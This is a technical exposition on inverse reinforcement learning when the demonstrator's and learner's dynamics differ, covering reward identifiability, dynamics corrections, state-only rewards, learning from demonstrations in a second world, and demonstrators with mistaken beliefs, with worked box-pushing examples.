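Liu and colleagues offer another defence, which uses the divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's state-action frequencies as a proxy for the gap in return. If the reward depends only on the state and action, a learner with the same frequencies as the demonstrator earns the same return, even under different dynamics. But this argument supports only the first of the two terms that DYNAIL minimises, not the second, which comes from the correction.

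### What a single world leaves undetermined

The correction also inherits any error in the learned reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given maximum-entropy policy. With the temperature set to 1, they are:

reward(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × average of v(s')

The average uses the dynamics of the world where the demonstrator acts. Any function v gives a reward under which π is optimal and v(s) is the value of state s. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10,000 reward values to find, but the policy supplies only 9,000 independent numbers. This leaves 1,000 degrees of freedom however rich the data, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises.

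If v is zero everywhere, the reward is log π. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods implicitly make a choice like this, which treats the demonstrator as ignoring the future. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call log π a "trivial estimator" that fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions when the dynamics change.

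The simple form of AIRL learns exactly this reward. Fu and colleagues show that the reward equals the demonstrator's *advantage*, which is roughly how much better an action is than the average action in the demonstrator's world. They call this reward "heavily entangled" with the dynamics.

The box example shows this entanglement if the reward comes one step after the push and depends on where the box ended up. The push itself then earns no reward. The demonstrator's advantage is −0.40 for pushing the box and −1.10 for leaving it in place. The gap of 0.7 is 0.9 − 0.2, so it already includes the 90% success rate on the demonstrator's floor. On the learner's floor, the gap should be 0.3.

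Adding the correction to the advantage reduces the gap to 0.19, which is fairly close to 0.3. The next table, which gives the learner's chance of pushing when it trains on each reward, shows that this closeness is a coincidence.

| Case | Advantage | Advantage + correction | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success pays 1 | 67% | 55% | 57% |
| Success pays 3 | 92% | 88% | 79% |
| Success pays 1, floors swapped | 57% | 48% | 67% |

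The gap needs to change by the difference in success rates times the value of a success, which is −0.4 in the first row, −1.2 in the second and +0.4 in the third. The correction changes it by −0.51, −0.51 and −0.37. The correction does not depend on the value of a success, and it lowers the value of a push even when pushing works better for the learner than for the demonstrator.

### Restricting the reward

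One way to remove the ambiguity is to make the reward depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the world's states are sufficiently connected, the learned reward is correct up to a constant. They also prove that no other kind of reward can remain valid under all dynamics.

Their experiments support the restriction. In random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, which still produced optimal behaviour after they replaced the dynamics. When the reward could also depend on actions, AIRL learned a shaped advantage that did only slightly better than random behaviour in the new world. They also disabled and shrank two front legs of a simulated ant. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned a new crawling gait and scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the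 true reward and −59 for a GAIL policy transferred unchanged.

A state-only reward cannot represent a dislike of an action itself. Rawat and Rust note in their survey that economic applications rarely satisfy the state-only restriction, because people's choices usually affect their payoffs directly. Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. In a study of serialised fiction that the survey describes, this action was to stop reading, with an assumed payoff of zero. Researchers cannot test such an assumption against the observed behaviour, because a model with the wrong value fits just as well.

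Even a state-only reward can misrepresent what the demonstrator wanted if the learner fits it in an environment with different dynamics. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* considers a learner that matches the demonstrator's state frequencies in a training environment of its choice. Different training environments produce different rewards, and the learner can't tell which reward is right without knowing the demonstrator's dynamics. The paper concludes that the learner cannot recover the demonstrator's true intention unless the training environment happens to be close to the demonstrator's.

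### What a second world adds

Choices from a second world can supply the missing information. Suppose that the demonstrator also works on the slippery floor, where it pushes 57% of the time instead of 67%. The log-odds of pushing fall from 0.7 to 0.3, and the only thing that has changed is the success rate:

0.7 − 0.3 = (0.9 − 0.5) × (value of a success − value of a slip)

A success must therefore be worth 1 more than a slip, which we could not have inferred from the choices on a single floor. ODIRL and DYNAIL lack this information because they have demonstrations from only one floor, although their classifiers learn the dynamics of both.

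Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, behaviour in two sufficiently different worlds determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple criterion for when two worlds are too similar. This happens when shaping r one way in the first world and another way in the second gives the same altered reward, because that reward and r then both explain all the behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for a proof that a reward can transfer without being fully identified, provided that the worlds' transition matrices are linearly independent.

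In practice, the worlds must differ enough for the change in log-odds to exceed the sampling error. If pushes succeeded 89% of the time on the second floor, the log-odds would change by only 0.01, while the sampling error from 1,000 choices is about 0.07.

Villin and colleagues' active method favours worlds where the demonstrator's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After an initial phase, their bound on the worst loss across the available worlds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. For a world outside the set, the bound shrinks at the same rate, except for a bias that more data cannot remove. The theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator's randomness is known. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing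 methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

### Using the ratio to estimate r

The ratio can also help to estimate r directly, if it enters the model of the demonstrator instead of the learner's reward. The demonstrator's dynamics do not depend on r, so fitting the maximum-entropy model means maximising:

average total r over the demonstrations − log Z(r)

The difficult part is the normalising constant Z, which sums over everything that could have happened in the demonstrator's world:

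Z(r) = sum over trajectories of p(s₁) × [product of p_demonstrator(s' | s, a)] × exp(total r)

A learner can estimate this sum from its own runs by dividing each term by the probability of producing that trajectory, p(s₁) × [product of p_learner(s' | s, a) × π(a | s)]. This gives:

Z(r) = average over the learner's runs of [product of p_demonstrator / p_learner] × exp(total r) / [product of π(a | s)]

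*Guided cost learning*, an earlier method that Rawat and Rust describe, uses importance weights to correct for sampling from a policy that differs from the one the current reward implies. Its samples come from the demonstrator's world, so the dynamics cancel. When the correction is for a change of dynamics, the ratio of the two worlds' dynamics stays in the weight.

In the box example with the safe action, suppose the learner pushes half the time. A quarter of its runs are successes, each contributing (1.8/0.5) × e, and a quarter are slips, each contributing 0.2/0.5. The other half, where it takes the safe action, contribute (e^0.2)/0.5 each. The average is 3.77, which equals Z on the demonstrator's floor. Once r is fitted, the learner trains on it in its own world without correction.

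The estimate has high variance, as is usual with importance weighting, because the ratios multiply over a run. Fu and colleagues reduce the variance from the policy part of the weights by adding a rough model of the demonstrator's actions to the sampling distribution, but this does not reduce the variance from the dynamics part.

When outcomes are random, the estimate also has the trajectory-level model's bias towards good luck. Suppose the demonstrator pushes 67% of the time and 90% of those pushes succeed. The learner already knows the rewards for a slip (0) and for leaving the box (0.2). Even with unlimited data, the trajectory-level likelihood gives an estimate of 0.80 for the reward for a success, when the true value is 1, because the model treats some of the demonstrator's good luck as choice.

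The remedy, as Rawat and Rust explain, is *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness of the policy. The demonstrator's choices then depend on a value Q for each action, and single-step weights are enough to estimate it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average over the learner's next states of [p_demonstrator / p_learner] × V(s')

V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the actions available in s. The learner looks for the r that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Without discounting, the learner's pushes give 0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.9, which is the correct value for the demonstrator's floor. The fitted reward for a success is 1.

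This approach is at least designed to estimate the right quantity, but it needs a restriction on r or demonstrations from a second world. It also needs the reach condition, because the learner can't reweight an outcome it never observes. The classifiers need data on the effects of undemonstrated actions in the demonstrator's world.

### Moving the corrected reward to a third floor

If f captured the demonstrator's aims, it would work under other dynamics too. Suppose a learner trains on a third floor using the slippery floor's corrected reward, which gives 1.588 for a success and −1.609 for a slip.

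| Success rate on the third floor | True value of a push | Value under the old f | Chance of pushing, true reward | Chance of pushing, old f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.27 | 67% | 74% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.63 | 62% | 61% |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.01 | 57% | 45% |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.65 | 52% | 30% |

Under the true reward, pushing the box is better than leaving it if the push succeeds more than 20% of the time, but under the old f the threshold is about 57%. The 90% row also matters because ODIRL is intended to return the policy to the demonstrator's world. If training continued there on the same f, the learner would overvalue pushing.

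The old correction is no longer always a penalty on average. For a given state and action in a third world, its average is:

KL( p_third ‖ p_learner ) − KL( p_third ‖ p_demonstrator )

The dynamics penalty becomes a bonus wherever the third world's dynamics are closer to the demonstrator's than to the learner's. One precaution is to store the estimate of r separately from the correction and discard the correction when the learner moves to another world. This removes the old penalty, but if the estimate of r is actually the demonstrator's advantage, it still depends on the demonstrator's dynamics.

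### Demonstrators who misjudge the dynamics

So far, the demonstrator has known how its own world works, but people often don't. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) considers demonstrators whose actions make sense given their mistaken beliefs about what those actions will do.

Suppose the demonstrator and the learner share the slippery floor, but the demonstrator believes that pushes succeed 90% of the time, so it pushes 67% of the time instead of 57%. The recorded pushes slip half the time, like the learner's, so the classifiers find no difference in dynamics and the correction is zero. An inverse reinforcement learning method that assumes correct beliefs attributes the extra pushing to the reward and estimates that a success is worth 1.8 instead of 1. A learner trained on that reward pushes too often, as the demonstrator did.

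The data do not contain the transitions the demonstrator expected, so no classifier can learn to recognise them. Reddy and colleagues infer them from the demonstrator's actions on tasks with known rewards, by looking for the dynamics under which those actions would have been close to optimal. One task is not enough, because a model in which every action leads straight to the goal could explain almost any behaviour. They therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that the outcomes the demonstrator expected are ones that some real action could produce.

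In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of a user with mistaken beliefs, but succeeded when given beliefs inferred beforehand. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

They also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the inferred beliefs corresponded to a slower game. An assistant then replaced each player's input with the action whose real effect best matched the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The models of belief were small, with at most seven parameters in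 the continuous tasks.

Known rewards also make it possible to infer people's beliefs outside the laboratory. Rawat and Rust mention a study that estimated professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves by assuming, reasonably, that they wanted to win the game. But the form of the reward limits what we can infer. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that the optimal actions for every possible reward on states and actions do not determine the dynamics. The optimal actions for rewards that depend on the next state usually do. To find out what a demonstrator believes about pushing, we should therefore use tasks whose reward depends on where the box ends up.
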